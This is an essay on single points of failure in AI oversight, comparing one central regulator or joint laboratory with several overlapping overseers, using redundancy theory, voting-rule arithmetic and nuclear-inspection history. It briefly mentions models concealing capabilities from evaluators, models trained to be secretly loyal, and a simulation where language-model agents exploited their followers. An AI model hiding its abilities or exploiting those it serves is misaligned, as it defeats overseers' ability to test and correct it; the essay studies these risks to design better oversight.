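# Single points of failure in AI governance: one institution or many

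## Why reliance on one overseer is a worry, and which single bodies have been proposed

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail, because nothing else does its job. The term comes from engineering. If a hospital draws all its power from one mains cable, that cable is a single point of failure, and adding a backup generator removes it. In AI governance, the parts are the regulators, international agencies, government testing institutes, outside auditors and company safety teams that oversee the firms developing AI. If a firm trains a dangerous model and only one of these bodies could notice, everyone's safety depends on that body being competent, honest and properly staffed at that moment.

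The hospital's generator is an example of redundancy, which in oversight means having more than one overseer able to catch the same problem. Redundancy does not protect against what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several parts fail at once. If the generator is in the same basement as the switchboard for the mains, for example, one flood stops both. Similarly, if two testing institutes run the same test on an AI model, a model that can fool the test will fool both.

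Polycentric governance is rule by several decision-making centres that are formally independent, overlap, and take account of one another. Its best-known advocate was the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Centralisation, by contrast, places the oversight of an issue under one umbrella body. It is a matter of degree, since states could centralise the writing of standards and still leave inspections to dozens of national bodies.

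### Where oversight rests on one body, and how that body fails

Oversight of AI can depend on one national regulator, one international agency, one safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually without power to block their release) or one company's internal process. Some of this dependence already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release with a level of access "that no other independent body has achieved", according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control.

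Elsewhere, the companies largely check themselves. In September 2026, President Trump brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Mengesha (2026) found in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing a model's capabilities and setting conditions for its release, and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. There may therefore be very few safeguards once a company decides to release a model.

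An overseer can fail because it is captured, disabled or honestly mistaken. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, or another special interest, instead of the public, and money is one way this happens. In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, proposed a single US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass review to enter the US market, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed to warrant it. Most of its money would probably come from the industry. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for urgent action* noted the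 difficulty of making a watchdog independent enough to challenge the companies that pay for it.

Governments can also misuse an overseer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a powerful central coordinator, warns that the regulator could become the threat by demanding backdoors, coercing companies into working with intelligence services, or retaliating against those that have lost political favour.

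Disablement happens when someone with authority over the overseer takes away its funds, staff or mandate. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the UK institute has no basis in legislation, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months for political rather than technical reasons. Its American counterpart, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since, has also had upheavals. Companies do the same to their own staff. Ough (2026) recalls in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that OpenAI's "Superalignment" safety unit, announced in 2023, was gone within a year.

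An independent, well-funded overseer can still make an honest error if its best test misses the danger. AI makes this harder to avoid, because a model able to conceal its capabilities from evaluators could pass even a compulsory evaluation, a problem *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also raises.

Some of these failures are much easier for outsiders to see than others. When a company dissolves a safety team, newspapers report it, and a legislator or another tester can try to fill the gap. But a captured or mistaken overseer keeps issuing approvals. Customers trust them, governments that might have run their own tests don't spend the money, and the gap stays open until something goes wrong. Such an overseer can be more dangerous than none, because nobody looks for a replacement. An institute can also be disabled without outsiders noticing, if it loses most of its testers but keeps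 its name and its place in the approval process.

### An inspectorate on the model of the IAEA

Many proposals for one international overseer are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear facilities. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, lists the functions that an AI agency could copy: safety standards, inspections, an emergency response system and a channel for sharing information. In some versions, the agency would mainly inspect advanced AI chips, much as the IAEA monitors uranium, to verify that the chips' owners use them for safe purposes.

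Counting chips is easier than seeing how developers train their models. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) contrasts enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine, with AI models, which developers train inside data centres with little outside visibility. Inspectors would therefore need access to the company as well as the building. They might need the kind of access that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promised outside evaluators in September 2026. Ough reports that he promised them desks and badges in Anthropic's offices, access to its training and safety procedures, and the right to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, including findings about the access they did not receive.

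The IAEA cannot punish violations. It reports them to its member states and the UN Security Council, which decide how to respond, and this arrangement has a mixed record. If an AI agency worked the same way, a permanent member of the Council could veto every measure against an offender. The Council would then be the single point of failure, and the agency could achieve nothing even if it did its own job perfectly.

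OpenAI has returned to the idea several times. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world may need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally (Arab News, *OpenAI’s Altman says world ‘urgently’ needs AI regulation*). He also warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", so he was asking for central coordination of a dispersed industry. In May, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed a US-led body that would include China. He suggested it could be built by connecting the US institute with other countries' safety institutes (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described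 the American position a little more softly, as opposed to formal global structures but possibly open to voluntary cooperation.

By July, Altman was proposing a US-led "forum" that would set standards, analyse risks and, according to SiliconANGLE, make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. The forum could then penalise rule-breakers by withholding the technology, whereas the IAEA has no penalty that bypasses the Security Council. Whoever controls the technology would also control this penalty, and for the leading models that is mostly American firms and their government.

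In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who had both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, complained that the United Nations did not appear in Altman's plan. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build regulatory capacity. It would not license every model. A coalition of committed states could start it without waiting for the United States and China, though they call both countries indispensable in the long run. Such an agency would add an overseer without removing any, so national regulators would remain if it collapsed. The danger is that every country might adopt the agency's tests and keep none of its own, so all would share the same errors.

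Governments have since made similar proposals. In September 2026, the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the United States and China, such a body would have few leading developers to inspect.

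On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Barbados by calling on states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The contents listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, but the list names no agency. A day later, Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because their makers had to answer for them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Aviation and medicine rely heavily on national regulators, though, so his comparison leaves open whether independent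 oversight means one body or many.

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* covers nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from internationalising five of them, including model evaluations, incident monitoring and oversight of the firms that provide computing power. The benefits are lower or mixed for chip distribution, which somewhat weakens the case for regulating chips like uranium.

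### A joint laboratory on the model of CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money and scientists from many countries. A "CERN for AI" would do the same for the most dangerous AI research, and in stricter versions states would ban that research everywhere else. In *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the UK's safety institute, supported an early version, a plan to turn the leading companies into a "Cern-like organisation". Wasil describes Hogarth's "island" as a highly secure facility where a joint international laboratory studies superintelligence. Wasil also quotes Hassabis calling a CERN for AI the "best path for the final few years" of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis told Axios in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI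 race's hazards* (2025) that rules for AI have to be international because nations will otherwise compete. The US standards body he proposed in 2026 is more modest, since it would test what companies build but let them keep building it.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed the idea in more detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would put safety ahead of speed, guard its work as closely as a nuclear weapons programme, and share the benefits among all member states. Members would ban all outside training runs above a certain amount of computing power (the proposed limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations) and require cloud providers to block them. They would also restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models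 as capable as existing ones, and would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their proposal. As programmers learn to do more with less computing power, a fixed threshold catches fewer dangerous systems, so members would have to keep lowering it. They also set aside the question of political feasibility. They cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large project can keep secrets, which is an odd choice because Soviet intelligence had sources inside it.

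MAGIC would both build AI systems and judge whether they were safe enough to continue, whereas an inspectorate only checks what others build. The proposal deliberately combines these jobs because a model may gain dangerous abilities during training, so an audit of the finished product can come too late, and somebody has to be able to abort the run. Inspectors would still be needed outside the joint laboratory because, as Wasil points out, a ban on outside research requires some way of detecting secret projects. The laboratory itself would be doing the most dangerous work, and it would go uninspected unless somebody also designed a check on it.

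### One project or several

Supporters of a single project argue that a company that fears being overtaken has a reason to skimp on safety, while a sole developer can stop when a test looks bad. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal for MAGIC, relies on a global cap on computing power to give researchers that freedom. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a developer able to stop for just a few months would gain a great deal once AI begins to speed up its own development. Supporters also argue that each separate project adds another chance of building a system that nobody can control.

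A single standard has advantages. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that a patchwork of state laws is difficult for regulators to enforce and diverts developers' resources from safety, and that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI has an obvious interest in facing one rulebook, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Having only one overseer also prevents forum shopping, which means choosing whichever of several overseers is most likely to give the answer one wants.

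A single institution can pool expertise. Chesterman and Hall observe that most states cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI. Ten institutes with a few competent testers each may well notice less than one institute that employs all of them. A joint laboratory would also have a larger budget to protect its models from theft. These are serious advantages that several weak overseers would lack.

The objection to a sole developer is that its internal checks become the only checks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues against merging the Western projects. Rival developers have the technical skill to recognise malpractice at another laboratory and a motive to expose it, and a merger would remove them. Someone inside the merged project could, for instance, train its models to be secretly loyal to a particular person, and few qualified outsiders would be left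 to find out. Power would also become more concentrated, because no competitor would force the project to sell its best systems and it would work closely with a single government.

The gain from ending the race may also be smaller than it looks. Regulation could restrain racing among several Western companies, which sometimes compete on safety too. Merging them might also prompt China to speed up. Forethought concluded in 2024, with a great deal of uncertainty, that centralisation is "probably net bad".

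Supporters reply that the project can include its own checks. Forethought's 2026 note tentatively favours an international project and models it on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s. Nine founding members would run the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and divide them among the founders. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could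 use the weights. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that the arrangement should be explicitly interim, with a time limit.

This partly answers the 2024 objection, which included the point that a project can drop its own rules once it is powerful enough. A government cannot as easily bypass the locks if it does not hold the encryption key. The locks guard against a member trying to seize the project, but do much less to prevent honest mistakes. If all nine founders rely on the same laboratory's safety report and the report is wrong, they will all approve the release. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a variation that comes closer to addressing this problem, in which fewer than ten laboratories coordinate as a network but each sets its own scientific direction. They concede that it would be harder to secure and control.

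## Theory: when a second overseer helps and when it does not

### Redundancy and shared causes

The idea that duplication can make a government safer came from engineering. The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, with an emergency landing he had been through. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot had steered with other parts of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and he thought public agencies could be reliable for the same reason.

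Administrators in Landau's day mostly regarded duplication as waste. In the 1960s the Pentagon used a new budgeting system to find overlapping projects, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, so that officials could pick the best one and drop the rest. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) points out that with only one project for each requirement, every project has to succeed. Landau also argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. A lone overseer that wrongly approves an AI model has no other verdict to compare with its own.

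Suppose an overseer misses one dangerous model in ten. If a second overseer also misses one in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same model 1% of the time. Three such overseers will all miss it 0.1% of the time. Each extra overseer makes total failure ten times less likely, even if no individual overseer gets better. Jonathan Bendor uses the same figures for car brake circuits in *Parallel Systems*, as quoted on the blog Farnam Street.

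The multiplication works only if the misses are independent, meaning that one overseer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes cases where engineers wrongly assumed independence. In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747, which can fly on one engine, lost all four in a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the warning as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. The backup computer was identical, so it did the same a few milliseconds later, and the rocket veered off course and disintegrated. Similarly, one budget cut could stop all of a government's testers, as the ash stopped all four engines, or the testers could all use the same flawed test, as the two computers ran the same software.

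Now suppose that each overseer misses 10% of dangerous models, and that a fifth of those misses have a cause that would make every other overseer miss the model too. Then 2% of dangerous models get past everyone, however many overseers there are. If the remaining misses are independent, two overseers together miss 2.7%, three miss 2.05% and ten miss 2.00%, so nearly all the improvement comes from the second overseer. Halving the shared part, from a fifth of misses to a tenth, would bring the rate for three overseers down to about 1.1%, which no number of extra overseers could achieve. The fifth is only an illustration, and the true share for AI overseers may be much higher. If nine-tenths of misses were shared, a second overseer would cut the rate only from 10% to about 9%.

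Engineers can estimate how much of their failure risk two components share by testing them together and counting how often both fail, but joint failures of very reliable components are too rare to measure this way. Backups can also break while nobody is using them. Downer recalls that in 1995 the US aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because a part kept mostly in reserve could fail without anyone noticing. An AI regulator that never used its emergency powers would carry a similar risk.

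Somebody also has to act on what the overseers find. If five safety institutes report to one minister who ignores them, the minister is the single point of failure. Similarly, an aircraft with spare engines needs a system or a pilot to recognise which engine has failed. In 1989, the crew of a British Midland 737 shut down the working engine by mistake and crashed near Kegworth.

### Whose approval a developer needs

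Three overseers can be much safer or much more dangerous than one, depending on how their verdicts combine. In the table, as before, three independent overseers each miss 10% of dangerous models, but now each also raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may approve | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| Two of the three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
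| Any one may block | 0.1% | 14.3% |

If approval from any one overseer is enough, the developer can forum-shop for the most lenient verdict, and a dangerous model is nearly three times as likely to get through as with a single overseer. If any one overseer can block a model, almost no dangerous models get out, but the overseers also stop about one safe model in seven. A majority rule lets through fewer dangerous models and stops fewer safe ones than a single overseer does, as long as the overseers' errors are independent.

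Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out the general case using organisations that choose investment projects. They compared two screens "in parallel", where one can still accept a project the other rejects, with two "in series", where both must accept it. If each screen accepts a project with probability *p*, screens in parallel accept it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and screens in series with probability *p*². The parallel probability is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*), whether the project is good or bad. Screens in parallel therefore let through more good projects and more bad ones, and which arrangement is better depends on how common the bad projects are and how much harm they do.

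The same comparison gives a rough test for AI. Suppose two of the overseers above review 100 models, one of them dangerous. Requiring both to approve a model, rather than either one, blocks about nine more safe models and cuts the chance that the dangerous one is released from 19% to 1%. The stricter rule is worth having if releasing the dangerous model would do more than about 52 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that could help someone start an epidemic easily meets that threshold, but one that sometimes gives bad tax advice probably doesn't. With more overseers, the number of approvals required can also be set between one and all. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats that number as something to choose along with the size of the committee.

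*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extends Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error, which for a space agency are launching a faulty shuttle and holding back a sound one. It applies the theory to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle in 1986. *Acceptable Risks*, Heimann's 1997 book, also covers the American drug regulator and describes agencies whose political superiors tell them both to let important technology through and to prevent every major accident. AI regulators are likely to face the same two demands. If the set of overseers stays the same, a stricter rule prevents more accidents but also holds back more sound technology.

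A good voting rule can also fail when the voters' errors share a cause. Under Forethought's rule, six of nine founders must agree to unlock a model's weights. If the founders judged independently and each wrongly approved 10% of dangerous models, at least six would approve the same model in about 0.006% of cases. If all nine relied on one laboratory report that wrongly cleared 10% of dangerous models, they would all approve that 10%.

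### Overseers with motives of their own

Unlike brake circuits, overseers can take bribes or leave the work to each other. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who act in their own interest. A regulator who learns something damaging about a company can offer to keep quiet in return for a favour, so a government that wants honest reports has to reward honesty at least as well. Laffont and Martimort showed that splitting the tasks, and the means of monitoring, among several regulators can make such deals easier to prevent. Each regulator has less discretion to trade for favours, and competition between them helps the public. The proof covers only side deals that the company would accept whatever it had to hide.

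Under such a split, one agency might track an AI company's computing power while another tests its models. To hide a dangerous training run, the company might have to corrupt both. But dividing the work this way does not create redundancy. If the testers make an honest mistake, the agency that tracks computing power has no test of its own to catch it. The split could therefore protect a government against capture and still leave it with a single point of failure for error.

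Adding a second overseer can also reduce effort. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political superior who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy aims and choose what to do and how hard to work. Having several can help when their aims differ from the superior's. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the superior wants, and several can then do worse than one because each may leave the effort to the others. The superior may not need a backup if it can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. This implies that a second overseer is most useful when the first one's loyalties are in doubt, and that adding one could make a conscientious overseer worse.

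Even moderate slacking can cancel the benefit of a second overseer. If a lone overseer misses 10% of dangerous models, and adding a second makes both less careful, so that each misses 32%, the two together still miss about 10%. The public then pays for two overseers, gets the same protection as from one, and probably feels safer.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave a similar warning about plans to put more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11, 2001 attacks. An added guard might be working for an attacker. Guards might each rely on the others to stay alert. The extra security might also make managers overconfident, so that they took risks they would otherwise have avoided.

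The size of these effects depends on the assumptions used. In Sagan's illustration of slacking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Total protection peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) changes one assumption, so that each added guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. Protection then rises to about 92% with five guards and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100%.

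Bunn found his version more plausible, since people around the world with experience of securing such sites employ large guard forces. With enough guards, a site can also require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. But he conceded that no public data could settle which curve was right, and suggested collecting some from exercises with mock attackers. Governments could run a similar test for AI by giving several institutes a model with a planted dangerous ability and counting how often all of them miss it. That would measure the combined effect of slacking and shared blind spots, although institutes that knew about the exercise would probably try harder than usual.

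### The case for many centres

Elinor Ostrom's argument for polycentric governance concerns how independent authorities can learn from and affect each other, as well as whether one can replace another. Nobody knows in advance which rules will work, so several authorities trying different rules should learn faster than one, and a bad rule does damage in only one place. Authorities close to a problem have local knowledge that a distant one lacks, which is why Ostrom distrusted uniform rules. Where their responsibilities overlap, authorities can monitor one another, and people who are badly served can move or find another provider. Anyone who wants to capture the system has no single target. Her evidence came from local services such as water and policing, and from shared resources such as forests.

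These arguments do not all apply equally well to advanced AI. Experiment is safe when failures stay local, but a model released under one lax authority can do harm in every country. Local knowledge matters a great deal for how a hospital or a school uses AI, but much less for training runs, where a few companies hold most of the knowledge. Mutual monitoring seems to apply well, provided that the authorities can see the same evidence. Whether having several authorities makes capture harder depends on the decision rule. If any authority may block a model, a company has to capture all of them, but if any may approve it, capturing the weakest is enough.

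In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016), who belongs to the same school of thought as Ostrom, describes both the ideal and its likely failings. In the ideal, authorities with overlapping responsibilities keep adjusting to one another, and a stable order emerges that none of them designed. In practice, he expects such systems to suffer from structural inequities, a bias towards small changes, great complexity, structural fissures, failures of coordination and a lack of clarity about values. Citizens also find it hard to organise, and may be unable to work out which official to blame when something goes wrong. That last problem would be serious in AI oversight, because after a disaster five bodies could each say that testing for that danger was another's job. McGinnis reports that supporters still expect better public services to make up for these problems more often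 than one might think.

Several plans for AI have a polycentric structure, whether or not they use the word. Lehane's linked safety institutes and Chesterman and Hall's international agency beside national regulators could each lose a member and carry on, which is an advantage if a government closes its institute. But having several institutions does not show that they would catch each other's errors, because they may not act independently. When Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea of polycentricity in 1961, they treated whether formally independent centres really act independently as an open question, to be settled case by case.

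*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) makes the same distinction for systems in which AI agents hold authority. Power may be spread over many centres that all behave alike. The paper cites 2025 research in which different language models gave similar answers to open-ended prompts, so several AI overseers might make similar mistakes.

### How large a group can keep its leader honest

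Their paper also offers a formal reason for having several centres that does not depend on backup. Agents can stay independent or join a group and let its leader decide for them. Members share the group's costs, so each pays less in a larger group. But the leader can exploit members, whose only defence is to leave, and a leader loses less from one departure when the group is larger.

The main example has 30 agents. A group pays a fixed fee of 1 per round, split equally, and each member except the leader also loses 0.6 by giving up control. An independent agent pays the whole fee alone. In a group of two, the follower loses 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is worse than independence. In a group of three, each follower loses about 0.93, so three is the smallest group worth joining.

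The upper limit on group size comes from the leader's temptation to exploit members. A leader can take 0.4 per round from a member, who is locked in for five rounds and then leaves for good. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, so the leader expects to gain about 1.96 in all. But once the member leaves, the fee is split among fewer people. In a group of *m*, one departure raises the leader's share by 1/(*m* − 1) − 1/*m*, which equals 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)), in every later round. The expected loss is about 2.26 in a group of seven, which is more than the gain, but only 1.70 in a group of eight, which is less. Accountable groups therefore have three to seven members, so a single centre for all 30 agents cannot be accountable in this way, and dividing them into accountable groups takes between 5 and 10 centres.

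This assumes that every exploited member finds out and leaves. If only half of them notice, and only half of those leave, the chance of punishment drops to a quarter. With the other numbers unchanged, a group of *m* is now accountable only if *m*(*m* − 1) is no more than about 12.1, down from 48.5. Groups must then have three or four members (4 × 3 = 12), which means 8 to 10 centres. Longer commitments also lower the limit on group size. If every exploited member notices and leaves, a lock-in of one round allows groups of up to 16, but a lock-in of 20 rounds allows only three. If the reasoning applied to treaties, a long notice period for withdrawal would make it harder for members to discipline an international agency.

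The result may not apply far beyond the game. Nobody in the game tests an AI model, makes an honest mistake or regulates a company; the leaders only decide whether to take from their own members. Each agent belongs to one group at a time, so no two leaders check the same thing. The result therefore supports having several centres, but not redundancy. Real regulators also answer to courts, auditors and the press, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, legal sanctions, reputation or members leaving together could keep a larger group accountable. The limits of seven and four are therefore no guide to how many members a real agency should have.

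They then had language models play the game in five matched pairs of simulations. Each simulation had 30 agents, all run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. One simulation in each pair started with everybody under one leader, and the other with everybody independent. Every exploited member left at the next opportunity, so the simulations did not test the case with weaker detection. Several centres kept emerging, and in 117 of the 200 periods at least two groups were within the accountable range of three to seven members. But groups grew beyond that range, sometimes to 14 members, then exploited people, broke up and formed again.

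Followers did slightly better after a dispersed start than after a centralised one. After the opening period, leaders exploited them 42.2% of the time with a dispersed start and 52.9% with a centralised one. Leaders took 91.9% of the gains from cooperation after a dispersed start and 104.4% after a centralised one, so followers in the centralised case ended up worse off than if they had stayed alone. The size of these differences is uncertain because there were only five pairs, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report them as descriptive.

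The threat of leaving was weak partly because leaders could find replacements. The theory assumes they cannot, but the simulations allowed new members to join and old ones to return. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same 1,988 decisions about exploitation, and it began exploiting someone new in 41.8% of them, against 31.8% for Luna. In the cases where only Sol did so, its written explanations were mostly about how soon departing members would be replaced, while Luna's were mostly about the higher fees to come. Real states are not so interchangeable. An AI agency could manage without most of its small members but could not replace the United States or China, so those two could discipline it by threatening to leave, while most others could not.

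## Evidence from other fields: treaties, inspectors, police, banks and auditors

How much a second overseer helps depends on how often overseers fail together, slack off or undercut one another. Formal models have to assume these rates, but older kinds of oversight offer some evidence about them. That evidence ranges from historical cases that scholars chose as illustrations to an experiment that assigned auditors at random.

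### Trade and environmental treaties

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of international treaties to ask whether one body or many should govern AI. They weighed six considerations: political power, cost, speed and adaptability, the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, forum shopping, and coordination.

A central body has more power than several separate ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Where nobody has such authority, treaties can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments corrected this only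 with the Kigali Amendment, which they adopted in 2016 (Cihon and colleagues date it to 2015) and are still phasing in. Central power also has a drawback. If national regulators deferred to a central AI agency as those negotiators deferred to the WTO, creating the agency would leave fewer checks than before.

Centralisation also saves money. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer states and campaign groups can't keep up with them all. Several AI bodies would compete for the same scarce machine-learning experts.

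But large agreements are slow to make. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. That total of eleven years is about the time from OpenAI's founding to the end of 2026. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A small group of like-minded states can move faster, but its rules bind only its members.

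Wide membership can also weaken the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left twice. Cihon and colleagues expect a central AI body to face the same choice between strict rules and wide participation.

The evidence on forum shopping and coordination is mixed. Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, and won a ban in the Ottawa Treaty. Separate bodies can also learn to coordinate without a central authority. The WTO grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many regional and bilateral ones, though this took decades.

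Cihon and colleagues argue that a single institution is easier to capture, because lobbyists have only one place to go. They cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2009 flu pandemic, but a review committee reported to the WHO in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the organisation's decisions. Cihon and colleagues also argue that having many institutions can favour powerful actors, which can afford to send representatives to every forum when smaller ones cannot. Adding AI overseers might therefore strengthen the largest companies, unless somebody pays for their critics to attend too.

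Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". It could block better attempts by surviving without achieving anything, or discredit them by failing publicly. A fragmented system would fail as badly only if all its parts broke at once, which a common-mode failure could cause. They suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation to keep a central body adaptable. For now, they would watch whether the existing bodies organise themselves.

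Their best example of central power has fared badly. In December 2019, two months before they presented the paper, the WTO's appeals court stopped functioning because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The court was a single point of failure, because a country that lost a case could then stall it by appealing to a court unable to hear it. The European Union and other members didn't set up a substitute until 2020, and it binds only the countries that join.

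These cases show that each problem can occur, but not how often. Cihon and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the successes and failures have many causes besides centralisation.

### What nuclear inspectors found, missed and were refused

Many AI governance proposals are modelled on the IAEA. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but saw only three or four buildings. After the war they found an area that safeguards inspectors had never entered, where Iraq had done most of its secret development work. Dimitri Perricos, who led the inspection team, described the discovery in a passage quoted by the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

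Inspections had concentrated on what states declared. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* explains that nobody trained or encouraged inspectors to look for signs of undeclared work, and that governments were reluctant to give the IAEA intelligence. Other states' intelligence, the natural backup, had also fallen short. According to *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a Stanford paper, outsiders had suspected the Iraqi programme but "grossly underestimated" it. The IAEA later wrote that a fuller declaration from Iraq, open sources and information from other states would together have revealed more about Iraq's intentions. From 1997, states began to accept an Additional Protocol, which requires them to report more and gives inspectors wider access.

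The agency can also be better informed than national governments. In March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain believed otherwise, and the agency could not stop them from invading. They found no such programme afterwards.

In Syria, another state found what the IAEA had missed. The site at Deir ez-Zor became public knowledge only after Israel bombed a building there in 2007, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). American officials said in 2008 that the building had been a secret reactor. Syria levelled the site and, in June 2008, stopped cooperating with the IAEA's inquiry. The IAEA reported in 2010 that it was still waiting for information from Israel. In 2011 it concluded that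 the building was "very likely" a reactor, according to UN News' *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011).

Confirmation came only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. In August 2026 they verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a site that Syria had disclosed the month before. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been "almost completed" (Zappei and Colborne, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). Israel's intelligence had therefore worked as a second check, but Israel used it to destroy the site and did not admit the raid until 2018. This left the inspectors with neither the intelligence nor an intact building to examine.

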